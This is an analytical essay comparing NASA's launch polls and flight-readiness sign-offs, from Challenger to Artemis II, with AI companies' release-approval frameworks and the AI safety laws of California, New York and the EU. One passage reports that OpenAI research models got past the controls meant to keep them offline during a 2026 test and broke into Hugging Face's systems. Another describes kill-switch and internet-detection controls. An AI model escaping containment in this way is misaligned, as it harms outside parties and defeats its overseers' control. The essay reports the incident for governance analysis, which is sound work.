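One manager had signed Thiokol's reversal after a divided meeting, and the disagreement was not reported further. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said that with that information they would not have launched below 53°F. But Aldrich told the commission that he would have reviewed the question in detail and could not say what he would have decided. Nobody raised the O-rings with either man the next morning, when managers considered a warning about ice from Rockwell, the maker of the orbiter, and polled the launch team for the last time.

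## Launch polls and readiness certificates from Challenger to Artemis II

Challenger's final poll took place during a planned hold, with nine minutes left on the countdown clock. The crew and everyone polled on the launch team answered "go". Less than thirteen hours earlier, Thiokol's engineers had argued that the boosters were too cold to fly. That argument did not come up in the poll, partly because of who is polled and what they answer for.

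### How a launch poll works

A countdown includes planned holds, when the clock stops so that teams can catch up. The final poll comes during the last hold, at a point in the countdown that varies by rocket. For Artemis II, launch director Charlie Blackwell-Thompson conducted it at 6:22 p.m. on 1 April 2026, with ten minutes left on the clock, according to NASA's *Artemis II Launch Day Updates* (2026).

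The person running the poll calls the stations one at a time over a voice loop, a shared channel that the launch team hears through headsets. On later shuttle flights, a NASA test director called about a dozen stations. They included the engineers in charge of the orbiter, of the fuel tank and boosters, and of the payload, as well as the flight director in Houston, the safety console, the Air Force range and the mission commander. The launch director then polled a shorter list of senior managers. Each person speaks only for their own area, which for the range is tracking the rocket and protecting the public.

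The person who answers "go" or "no go" in a launch poll may be summarising the opinions of many people who are not on the loop. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that during a launch he and his colleagues were on a separate communication net with staff in Huntsville and in a backup firing room.

Launch commit criteria restrict the answer further. If a reading breaks a firm limit, the station is "no go" whatever its engineers think, unless someone with the authority waives the limit. Some of these limits have little to do with the rocket. Launch director Mike Leinbach's slides for NASA's *STS-114 Flight Readiness Review* (2005) include a criterion for the system that starts the high-speed cameras filming liftoff. Other criteria are advisory, and managers may launch outside the limit but must discuss it first.

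Mulloy called Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, late on 27 January because an advisory criterion covered the weather in the area where ships would recover Challenger's boosters. Winds of 50 knots were driving the ships away, and he warned Aldrich that they would probably be about 40 miles from the recovery area at launch. Mulloy's main worry was losing the parachutes. Aldrich decided to proceed. No criterion covered the temperature of the booster joints, so Mulloy had no similar prompt to mention the O-rings, and he did not raise them in the call.

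A "no go" keeps the clock stopped while engineers try to fix the problem, and if they run out of time the launch director calls off the attempt. Artemis II came close to this at 5 p.m. on launch day. The range had a communication fault with the flight termination system, which lets ground engineers destroy a rocket that veers off course. NASA announced that the launch would be "no-go" without assurance that the system would work. Engineers devised a test of the hardware, and NASA reported the problem resolved at 5:15. Because the requirement was firm, the team could discuss how to meet it rather than whether the risk was tolerable.

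After the poll, a computer runs the countdown, but people can still stop it. The consequences for Artemis II depended on how late they did so:

- With six minutes left, the team could hold for almost the whole launch window.
- Between six minutes and 90 seconds, it could hold for up to three minutes. A longer hold would send the clock back to ten minutes.
- After 90 seconds, any stop would send the clock back to ten minutes, provided enough of the window remained.
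- Once the automated launch sequencer had taken over, about 30 seconds before liftoff, any stop would end the attempt for that day.

The cost of a delay, c in the earlier incentive model, therefore jumps in the last half minute. An engineer who would stop the count over a doubtful reading with ten minutes left might let the same reading pass with twenty seconds left. Polling people before the terminal count gets their answers while a "no go" still costs fairly little.

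### Ice on the launch pad

On the night before Challenger's launch, forecasters expected about eleven hours in the low twenties Fahrenheit. Crews would normally have drained the pad's water pipes, but the launch was too close, so they let the water trickle to keep the pipes from freezing, which NASA had never tried before. In a stiff wind, the water froze over much of the service tower, including the astronauts' route to the emergency escape baskets.

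An ice team inspected the pad three times. During the second inspection, B. K. Davis used an infrared thermometer and measured about 25°F on the left booster and about 8°F near the bottom of the right one, where the joint that failed was. The team did not report these readings because no launch commit criterion covered surface temperature. Gene Thomas, the launch director, later said he would have expected to find the joint's temperature limit in the criteria, since his team relied on that document for most launch decisions.

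Rockwell, which built the orbiter, was worried about ice hitting the heat shield tiles. Rocco Petrone, the president of its space transportation division, was in California, and two of his vice presidents, Robert Glaysher and Martin Cioffoletti, were at Kennedy. Rockwell's engineers calculated that ice falling from the tower would miss the orbiter. But they couldn't predict where ice on the launch platform would go when the engines lit, or how much the boosters would suck in as they ignited. At 8:45 a.m. Florida time, Petrone telephoned his managers at Kennedy and told them to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell considered the launch unsafe.

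The mission management team, the senior managers who oversee a flight from two days before launch, met at 9 a.m. with Aldrich in charge. He asked NASA's engineers first. Horace Lamberth of Kennedy reported that falling ice would miss the orbiter in the current 10-knot wind and even at 15 knots. Richard Colonna, the orbiter project manager, said that Houston's results were similar and that any ice that did reach the orbiter would be light and strike at a shallow angle. They and Tom Moser, the director of engineering in Houston, recommended launching. Aldrich then asked the two Rockwell vice presidents for their position, of which the commission collected six descriptions.

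| Person | Rockwell's position, as he later described it |
|---|---|
| Petrone, in California | It was unsafe to fly |
| Glaysher, at the meeting | Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly" |
| Cioffoletti, at the meeting | Rockwell did not have enough data to be sure that nothing would hit the orbiter |
| John Peller, Rockwell's vice president of engineering, who spoke to Moser by telephone | Serious damage was unlikely, but he could not prove that it wouldn't happen |
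| Aldrich, running the meeting | Rockwell would not give an unqualified "go", but did not ask him to stop |
| Lamberth, at the meeting | It did not sound like Rockwell's usual "no-go" |

The six men's accounts differ mostly in emphasis, though all were given after seven people had died, and Rockwell and NASA each had reasons to remember the conversation in their own favour. Everybody agreed that Rockwell had mentioned a risk it could not quantify, and Peller volunteered that he had never said "no-go". Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the commission, told Petrone that people at the launch conferences he had attended had to answer "go" or "no go", not "maybe". Petrone replied that Rockwell had answered that question at earlier meetings, but this one was a technical evaluation.

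If Aldrich had treated anything short of "go" as "no go", Glaysher's statement would have stopped the launch until someone resolved his doubt. Rockwell could also have been clearer. NASA had told everyone to contact Aldrich or his superior, Jesse Moore, with any objection about the weather, but Rockwell contacted neither man after the meeting. The commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous and did not conclude that NASA had overridden a "no go". But it called the decision to launch questionable and noted that NASA seemed to be asking a contractor to prove the launch was unsafe, as Thiokol's managers had felt obliged to do the night before.

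Aldrich allowed extra time for the ice to melt and sent the inspectors back for a last look. They reported no significant change. The commission found that ice played no part in the accident, but thought NASA should have told the crew about the ice on their escape route.

### Why the O-ring dispute never reached the top

Richard Smith, the director of Kennedy, told the commission that he, like Moore, Aldrich and Thomas, had not known of Thiokol's objections. At Marshall, Stanley Reinartz had chosen not to tell Aldrich, and William Lucas thought the signed telefax had settled the matter. Both choices reflected an approval system in which each level dealt with its own problems and certified the result to the next.

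NASA numbered these levels from the top. Contractors, at Level IV, certified their hardware in writing to project managers such as Mulloy at Level III, who certified it to Aldrich at Level II. Moore chaired the final review at Level I. Mulloy regarded the O-rings as a Level III problem that had been resolved at that level, and he noted that many such problems never reached Aldrich. Kutyna compared this to arguing with Boeing for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, and thought somebody should at least tell the pilot.

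The people at the top were also unfamiliar with the dispute because of how Marshall had classified earlier damage. Each project had to log any flight anomaly and close it formally with Aldrich's office. Aldrich found that the booster project had not counted O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the log. The later readiness reviews he examined recorded only that there had been another instance and that it was not a concern. Aldrich, Moore and Thomas did not know that Mulloy had waived a launch constraint on the joint for six flights in a row. Mulloy testified that everyone had known about the O-ring problem and that it was in the review record, but Marshall had left it out of the reviews that officials relied on to approve Challenger's last flight.

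### What the tapes preserved

NASA recorded voice loops on launch day. Spaceflight Now's timeline, *The Challenger Accident*, draws on mission control's audio circuits, the public commentary and a NASA transcript of the crew's intercom, and it times many events to a fraction of a second. The evidence for the previous night's teleconference is much rougher. The commission's account of it cites no tape and relies on Thiokol's charts, the signed telefax, testimony and a few documents such as the handwritten notes Judson Lovingood of Marshall made during the first call at 5:45 p.m.

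A tape of the call could have settled several disputes in the testimony and shown how forcefully Mulloy and George Hardy had objected, but it would not have captured what people said in Utah while the line was muted.

Yet investigators would have learned little from a recording of the final poll about why people approved the launch, because a "go" doesn't include reasons. Thiokol's charts and telefax were far more informative because the company had set out its reasoning twice in one evening and reached opposite conclusions.

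### New rules for certificates and meetings

NASA's *Report to the President* (1986) reprints the commission's three recommendations that bear directly on sign-off. The commission said NASA should record flight readiness reviews and mission management team meetings. The flight commander, or a representative, should attend the readiness review, take part in accepting the vehicle and certify that the crew is properly prepared. NASA should also set a policy on who can impose and remove launch constraints.

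NASA assigned the astronaut Robert Crippen to work out the changes. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* describes the results as of 1987. Each project manager and contractor had to sign the certificate of flight readiness at the review two weeks before launch. At a second meeting the day before launch, the projects and contractors had to sign an endorsement confirming that they were still ready. NASA would record both meetings and publish minutes. The director of flight crew operations would certify that the crew was prepared and had no unresolved issues with the mission or the hardware. Only the director of the whole shuttle program could now approve or waive a launch constraint, and the readiness review would cover each mission's constraints.

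The endorsement might not have helped at all in January 1986. The mission management team met at 2 p.m. on the 27th, and Thiokol's engineers gathered to discuss the cold at about 2:30, so anyone signing for the boosters at the afternoon meeting would have signed too early to take that discussion into account. Recording would have captured Glaysher's exact words at the 9 a.m. meeting, but the new rule would not have covered the Thiokol teleconference, which was neither a readiness review nor a meeting of the mission management team.

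The change to launch constraints looks more valuable. Mulloy had been able to waive a constraint on his own project's hardware without anyone above him knowing. Under the new rule, he would have needed the program director's signature, so the director would have had to hear about the O-rings before every flight. Having to report the problem could have improved the decision, even if the director knew less about seals than Mulloy did.

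### Two "no-go" signatures in 2006

The most revealing certificate since Challenger is the one for STS-121, the shuttle Discovery's July 2006 flight. In 2003, a 1.67-pound piece of insulating foam had broken off Columbia's external tank and made a hole in the shuttle's wing, and the crew died on re-entry. On the next shuttle flight, Discovery's in July 2005, a one-pound piece came off a different part of the tank. NASA removed the foam ramps responsible, but engineers still worried about the ice-frost ramps, smaller pieces of foam that covered 37 metal fittings.

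The largest piece known to have come off an ice-frost ramp in flight weighed an estimated 0.09 pounds. Computer models indicated that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away and cause catastrophic damage if one hit the wrong place. NASA's new design had failed in the wind tunnel, so managers chose to fly the old one while engineers worked on a better replacement.

NASA's engineers rated the hazard "probable/catastrophic". Harwood (2006), in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*, explained that this meant a catastrophe was probable over about 100 flights, although NASA planned only about 17 more. If "probable" means an even chance, the risk is about 0.7% per flight and 11% over 17 flights. This is only an illustration, but it may explain why one group could consider the hazard unacceptable for the program while another was willing to accept it for a single launch.

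Before the flight readiness review for STS-121 began, a NASA spokesman expected a "go" from everybody at the table, according to Space.com's *NASA Shuttle Managers Discuss STS-121 Launch Plan*. When the two-day review ended on 17 June 2006, Bryan O'Connor, NASA's chief safety officer, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, did not concur with the launch. O'Connor, a former astronaut, had chaired the safety panel that NASA created after Challenger. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reported that propulsion engineers from three NASA centers had also called the risk unacceptable.

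Each man wrote by hand on the certificate that he was "no-go" but did not object to the flight proceeding. O'Connor acknowledged to reporters that this looked contradictory, and explained that he objected to the program flying with those ramps but that a higher authority could accept the risk. A dissenter would normally appeal to the administrator, Mike Griffin. But Griffin had attended the review and formally accepted the risk the day before everyone signed, so an appeal would have gone to someone who had just heard the arguments and decided.

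Both men also distinguished between losing the shuttle and losing its crew. If foam damaged Discovery in orbit, the astronauts could attempt a repair or wait in the International Space Station for a rescue shuttle. In a joint statement two days after the review, the two men said they believed the crew could return safely, but that NASA should redesign the ramps before flying (NASA, 2006). But the rescue shuttle would have had the same ramps, and O'Connor admitted that clearing it for launch would have been a hard decision.

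Griffin thought the engineers had rated the hazard too severely. He also had a deadline, because the shuttle was due to retire in 2010 and NASA needed it to finish building the space station. He said openly that he was accepting a risk to the program, and that he would not want to continue the program after another major accident during a launch. Discovery took off on 4 July after weather delays and landed safely on 17 July.

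O'Connor and Scolese did not hold a named sign-off in the strict sense, since the launch went ahead without their approval. Griffin's acceptance of the risk was the approval that counted. Their signatures recorded the disagreement on the certificate itself. Unlike Thiokol's telefax, the certificate showed any reader that the two officials most directly responsible for safety and engineering had said no.

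O'Connor said he had voted against launching to make sure that the decision was made at the highest possible level. That suggests he was using his vote to get information to the right person, which is one way a sign-off can improve a decision. The two statements could also have protected both men whether or not Discovery came back, because they recorded an objection without blocking the launch. We can't rule out that motive from the certificate alone, but they had argued their case to Griffin before he decided and defended it to reporters before the flight, which people who only want a defence for later don't usually do.

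### Artemis II

Artemis II had more than one poll, and each covered only the next step. At the flight readiness review on 12 March 2026, the teams polled "go" to proceed toward a launch on 1 April, subject to finishing some open work, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Readiness Polls Go to Proceed Toward April Launch* (2026). Lori Glaze, who was leading NASA's exploration programs, told reporters after the review that this was a test flight and "not without risk" (Fox News, 2026). KWBU's *Artemis II leaders unanimously vote to move forward with mission in April* (2026) reports that the leaders and astronauts agreed unanimously.

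A "go" with conditions is normal at this stage. Moore had declared Challenger ready on 23 January 1986 in much the same terms, pending open work and a satisfactory countdown. Rockwell's qualified answer was different. Open work is a list of tasks that somebody can check off, but nobody could resolve Rockwell's uncertainty about the ice in the time available.

Two days before launch, the mission management team under John Honeycutt met again, and associate administrator Amit Kshatriya told reporters the team had found nothing to prevent the launch, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis II Ready to Go on April 1, Weather Permitting* (2026). The boosters came from Northrop Grumman, which now owns Thiokol's booster business. On launch day, Blackwell-Thompson polled "go" at 7:33 a.m. for loading the rocket's fuel, according to Starlust's *Artemis II launch director gives official 'go'* (2026).

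Besides the fault at the range, engineers dealt with a launch abort system battery that appeared too hot. They concluded that the sensor was probably at fault and the launch could proceed. NASA's public update covers this judgment in two sentences. The team extended the ten-minute hold to finish its preparations. NASA then reported a unanimous "go" in the final poll, without naming the people who gave it, and Artemis II lifted off at 6:35 p.m. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 2* (2026) reports that the mission management team polled "go" again the next day, for the engine burn that would send the crew toward the Moon.

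The polls for Challenger and Artemis II were both unanimous. A unanimous poll could mean that nobody had a serious doubt, that engineers had already resolved every doubt, or that someone with a doubt kept quiet. An investigator would need records of the discussions before the poll to tell which, and NASA has far more reason to release those after an accident than after a successful launch.

### Successful flights and stopped launches

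Discovery's safe return is very weak evidence of whether Griffin or the two dissenters were right, because it was almost equally likely under either view. If the risk was 0.7%, the chance of a safe return was 99.3%. If Griffin was right and the risk was close to zero, the chance was close to 100%.

Even a long run of successes can mislead. Mulloy objected to a new temperature limit partly because the shuttle had flown 24 times without one. But if every flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still have been 38%. Those flights had also all been warmer than the launch he was discussing, so they were even weaker evidence of its safety.

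People who say no are just as hard to judge. Richard Feynman remarked to Roger Boisjoly at the hearings that even on Challenger's last flight, five of the joints had held. If Boisjoly had argued that cold joints always fail, the flight would have proved him wrong, although he was right to want it stopped. If Thiokol had stood by its first recommendation, NASA would have launched on a warmer day and Boisjoly might have gained a reputation for excessive caution.

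Researchers seldom study the many launches that a poll or a launch director stopped, because there is no wreckage and usually no inquiry. In a later account, Aldrich recalled that the shuttle flight before Challenger's lifted off on its seventh scheduled attempt, after the crew had strapped in five times. On 10 January 1986, managers had gone ahead with the countdown despite a marginal forecast, then called off the launch in a downpour, but nobody can say which of these stops prevented an accident.

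Stopping a launch is not always the safe choice. At the meeting on 25 January, Challenger's managers were expecting temperatures in the mid-sixties. They called off the launch on the 27th because of crosswinds, a reasonable decision under their rules, but the delay moved the flight to the coldest morning on which a shuttle had ever launched.

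## What AI safety frameworks and laws require of the people who approve a release

NASA approves one launch at a time, and many people sign or speak for their own part of it. AI companies have far fewer approvers, and they don't always approve models one at a time. Anthropic's most formal approval covers all of its publicly released models at once and happens two to four times a year. The companies wrote most of the rules for these approvals themselves and can change them. California and the European Union now regulate AI safety too, but they place duties mainly on companies, not on the person who approves a release.

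### How Anthropic approves a Risk Report

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Under it, Anthropic approves a Risk Report in four steps:

1. The company's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well.
3. The chief executive and the RSO receive the report together with the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and which development or release plans may follow from it.
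4. They promptly send the report, their decision and the staff's criticism to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects members of the board.

The second and third steps address a weakness of the Thiokol telefax, which left out the engineers' objections. Executives who receive the criticism cannot easily plead ignorance later, and the directors can compare the decision with the objections.

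In giving approval, the two executives accept a risk, as Mike Griffin did for the shuttle in 2006; they do not declare the models safe. The report has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and why. The executives could honestly sign a report that describes a serious risk.

Anthropic requires more approvals for some decisions based on what it calls marginal risk analysis. Its experts might conclude that the industry's models together pose a high risk, but that Anthropic's own models add little to it because competitors have similar ones. A report that relies on this argument must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors, set out any benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve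 the report.

The extra approvals make sense because every company can use this argument at the same time. It resembles the excuse Thompson rejected, that someone else would have done the same thing anyway. But the extra approvals are required only if the argument played a major role, and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the RSO. So the RSO, one of the two people who normally make the final decision, helps decide whether anyone else must approve it. The directors and trustees receive the report either way and could dispute the RSO's reading, though perhaps only after the decision.

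### Models released between reports

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. Each report covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that date might not be covered until the next report, months later.

Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a new model that is significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. If only staff use the model, Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose a significantly greater risk of committing sabotage or automating research. The four approval steps apply to Risk Reports but not to these analyses.

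The RSO's duties also include approving "relevant" decisions about developing or deploying models, which is the duty that covers releases. The policy does not define "relevant" or require Anthropic to publish the approvals. These approvals are Anthropic's closest equivalent to the "go" before a launch, and outsiders can see much less of them than of the Risk Report.

In each report, Anthropic must also consider whether certain decisions made since the last report to let staff use powerful new models still look reasonable given what it has learned. Few space launch decisions are reviewed this way unless something goes wrong. This review is a form of process accountability, because the executives have to defend how they decided even if no harm followed. The drawback is that the same executives approve the report in which Anthropic assesses their decisions.

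### What changed between versions 2.2 and 3

Until February 2026, Anthropic made its approval decisions model by model. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, the company tested each notably more capable model, and its experts wrote a Capability Report arguing that the model was still well short of certain dangerous abilities. One such ability was significantly helping people with a basic scientific education produce biological or chemical weapons. If the experts could not make that case, the company had to treat the model as having the ability and add stronger safeguards.

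A Safeguards Report then went to the chief executive and the RSO, who decided whether the new protections met the standard. If the protections weren't ready and no temporary measure was good enough, Anthropic had committed to withdrawing the model. It would also pause training of comparable or stronger models until its security was adequate.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Occasion | A notably more capable model, or new safeguards for one | Every three to six months |
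| Question for the chief executive and RSO | Is the model far enough below the danger thresholds, or well enough protected? | Is the risk assessment adequate, and do the benefits justify the risks? |
| Staff criticism | Mainly for improving later assessments, though likely to come before high-stakes decisions | Goes to both executives before they decide |
| Board and Trust | Learn of the decision before the company moves forward | Learn of it promptly after approval, and must approve when marginal risk plays a major role |

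Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy worked a little like launch commit criteria. The executives still judged whether a model had crossed a threshold, but once it had, the policy prescribed the response. In version 3, the company keeps its thresholds mostly as recommendations for the whole industry and promises to follow them only in certain circumstances, for example when it has a clear lead over its competitors. Its reason is that a company that paused alone might leave AI development to less careful ones.

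The thresholds had also become hard to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out the one for automating AI research required assessments more subjective than it would like. It no longer had a measure as clear as wind speed, where a limit works because people can agree on the reading.

The new version probably gives the two executives better information and constrains them less. They see the staff's criticism before every Risk Report decision, which could help them tell safe releases from unsafe ones. But the threshold for approval now depends more on how much risk they are willing to accept. The board and the Trust are no longer guaranteed notice before a release, though they can now veto one kind of argument.

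In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI judged it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It also noted that Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting and worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The chief executive and the RSO also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months, and Anthropic argued that rushing made the tests worse. That may well be right, but the extension still resembles Lawrence Mulloy's waivers at Marshall, in that the people bound by a limit helped to relax it. However, Anthropic needs its board's approval and publishes each change,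 while Mulloy's superiors did not know about his waivers.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer's other jobs

Besides approving reports and decisions, the RSO checks that major contracts fit the policy, makes sure the policy has enough resources, and receives staff reports of possible violations.

The people who have held the post also had senior jobs at the company. According to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan succeeded Sam McCandlish, co-founder and chief technology officer. Both men had inside knowledge of the models, which helps in judging a technical argument. But a chief science officer also wants the research to go well, and a founder normally owns a substantial part of the company. Thompson's worry about overseers applies here because each man's career gave him both his knowledge and a stake in the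 outcome.

Anthropic is much stricter about the outsiders who review its Risk Reports. A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers must have neither a financial interest nor a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. Anthropic should also avoid reviewers whose income depends entirely on working with AI companies. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer and, since April 2026, can request a review itself. No comparable rule covers the RSO, and the policy does not specify who appoints or dismisses that person.

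These reviewers comment on a report but do not approve it. Anthropic is required to use them only if the Trust asks, or if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and its public version omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it and have 30 days to respond, so they may publish their objections after the two executives have signed.

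Other checks deal with the RSO's conflicts more directly. Staff can report a suspected violation to an executive who does not report to the RSO, and complaints about the RSO also go to a board member. At least 200 employees must receive the complete Risk Report. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance received it, but Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the material is highly sensitive. A third party also checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. That check would catch a missing approval, but it does not cover whether the decisions were sound.

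The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. Both have to approve a report, so presumably either can stop it. An RSO would need to feel secure in the job to stop a report that the chief executive wanted to approve.

### OpenAI separates advice from approval

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires staff to test every frontier model before public release and submit a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The framework also covers some systems that only employees use and significant changes to existing models, such as publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. If a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, the SAG also receives a Safeguards Report. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest stronger ones. It must keep its demands as targeted and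 non-disruptive as possible.

OpenAI's framework makes the company's leadership responsible for "go/no-go decisions" and for accepting any remaining risk. It defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership also appoints the chair and members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), who serve one-year terms. Leadership can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

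The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can review decisions and require reports from leadership. The board can reverse a decision. Anthropic's policy contains no power as clear as that one. Its board and the Trust receive most Risk Reports after approval, although a board can ordinarily overrule the executives it employs.

Because OpenAI can release a model without a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), only leadership's decision can count as a named sign-off, and only if somebody records who made it. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for a major release, and to document the SAG's reasoning internally, but it does not promise to name the approver. People outside the company might never learn whether the chief executive or a delegate approved a particular model.

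OpenAI may also lower its safeguards in response to a competitor, if it can rigorously confirm that the other developer has released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI sets these conditions where Anthropic adds approvers. The conditions are harder to satisfy with a vague argument, but the same person who wants the release can decide that the company has met them.

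In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how it meets its legal obligations. The framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European Union's code. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for European purposes. The framework refers readers back to the *Preparedness Framework* for who approves releases. OpenAI was still applying the *Preparedness Framework* to a new model in September 2026, according to its *Path to Astra*.

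The newer document adds to the approval a requirement that OpenAI write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Kilminster's telefax would have been better if it had included such a condition, for example that the second O-ring could be relied on only for about the first tenth of a second.

### Reviews before a model leaves research

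An AI model can cause harm before anyone has to sign off on its release. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so there was no release decision at which anyone could have stopped it.

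OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and graded feedback. Ideally, the documents would be a safety case, the kind of structured, evidence-based argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to put it into practice.

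OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article about the document, both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release. The SAG may examine the decision at each stage, and the board's committee oversees them all. When employees disagree about whether to make an incident public, the SAG decides.

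Staged reviews resemble NASA's separate polls for fuelling a rocket and launching it. Moving a model from research to staff use is a big step because the model gains access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. But a group that "may" examine a decision has less influence than one whose approval is required. The reviews will work as named sign-offs only if OpenAI requires a particular person to approve each step.

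OpenAI has also made it easier to stop research that is under way. Its central control system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and monitoring software automatically halts a job if it detects that the model has reached the internet.

### Five other companies

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI also published safety frameworks in 2025. Companies revise these documents often, and the table describes the 2025 versions.

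| Company | Approver | Person or committee | What needed approval | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Corporate governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council | Committee | The safety case for a model that had reached a critical capability level | None specified for the approval; information for governments in some serious cases |
| Microsoft | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | People, by office | A recommendation to deploy the model | Evaluations and risk classification |
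| Meta | A leadership team | Committee | The release, after a review of remaining risk | Model cards and research papers |
| Amazon | Senior leadership | Group | Safeguards for a model that had crossed a critical threshold | Safety evaluation information at launch |
| xAI | No release approver specified; "risk owners" for particular hazards | People, by hazard | Not specified | Benchmark results at major releases |

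None of the five promised to publish the name of the person who approved a model. Microsoft came closest to a named sign-off. Its executive officers had to decide whether to accept a written recommendation, though they could delegate that decision. Microsoft also made its framework subject to internal audit and board oversight, which gave people other than the approvers a reason to examine the process.

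A council has an advantage over a single executive because its members can know about different hazards. It is also prone to the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané found, particularly if the minutes record only a joint decision. Amazon partly avoided this by specifying that when a model crossed a threshold, the report would go to the senior vice president for the team that built it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers, so those people could not assume that the warning had gone to somebody else.

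xAI's risk owners look the most like NASA's subsystem managers, since each would answer for one danger such as cyberattacks or loss of control. But their task was to reduce the risk, and the framework did not require their agreement before a release. A manager who owns a hazard and cannot stop a launch may end up with the blame and none of the authority.

### Legal duties in California, New York and the European Union

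California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and how its internal governance practices ensure that staff follow the procedures. The law does not require any particular officer to sign a release decision, and the company pays any penalties.

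A voluntary approval rule can still become legally binding under SB 53. If a company's framework requires its chief executive to approve every model, releasing one without that approval could be a violation. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, used the same reasoning in September 2026 when it alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing models without assigning the risk tiers described in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

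The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Forlini that companies choose their own rules and only have to follow them. That gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague rules. A rule that "the chief executive and the RSO must approve" is much easier to violate, and to check, than one that "leadership will consider the risks." Anthropic also handles some of SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents, so breaching its *Responsible Scaling Policy* would not necessarily break the law.

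New York came closer to requiring a responsible individual. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required large developers to designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance with their safety protocols, but it did not require those personnel to approve each model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that made it more like California's law.

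The European Union has the most detailed rules on who should do what, in the safety chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The code divides responsibility into four parts:

- **Oversight** can go to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** of the risks goes to executives who run the activities that create them, such as the head of research or of product.
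- **Support and monitoring** goes to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run those activities.
- **Assurance** that the process is adequate goes to internal auditors or outside assessors.

A company that adopts this arrangement is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly, though other companies may meet the requirement in other ways. The code does not require anyone to sign a release decision. Its most useful rule for named sign-off separates ownership of risks from monitoring. A chief science officer who serves as RSO could own the risks under this scheme, but if he also ran research, the company would need someone else as the independent monitor.

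### Separate certificates and executive approval

NASA collects signatures for the separate parts of a vehicle before a senior official accepts the whole, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI require approval only for the release as a whole. Specialists in biological weapons, cybersecurity or model behaviour may write most of the evidence, but neither company's framework requires them to certify their part by name. If a test later proved badly flawed, investigators would know which executive approved the release but might have to work out who had vouched for the test.

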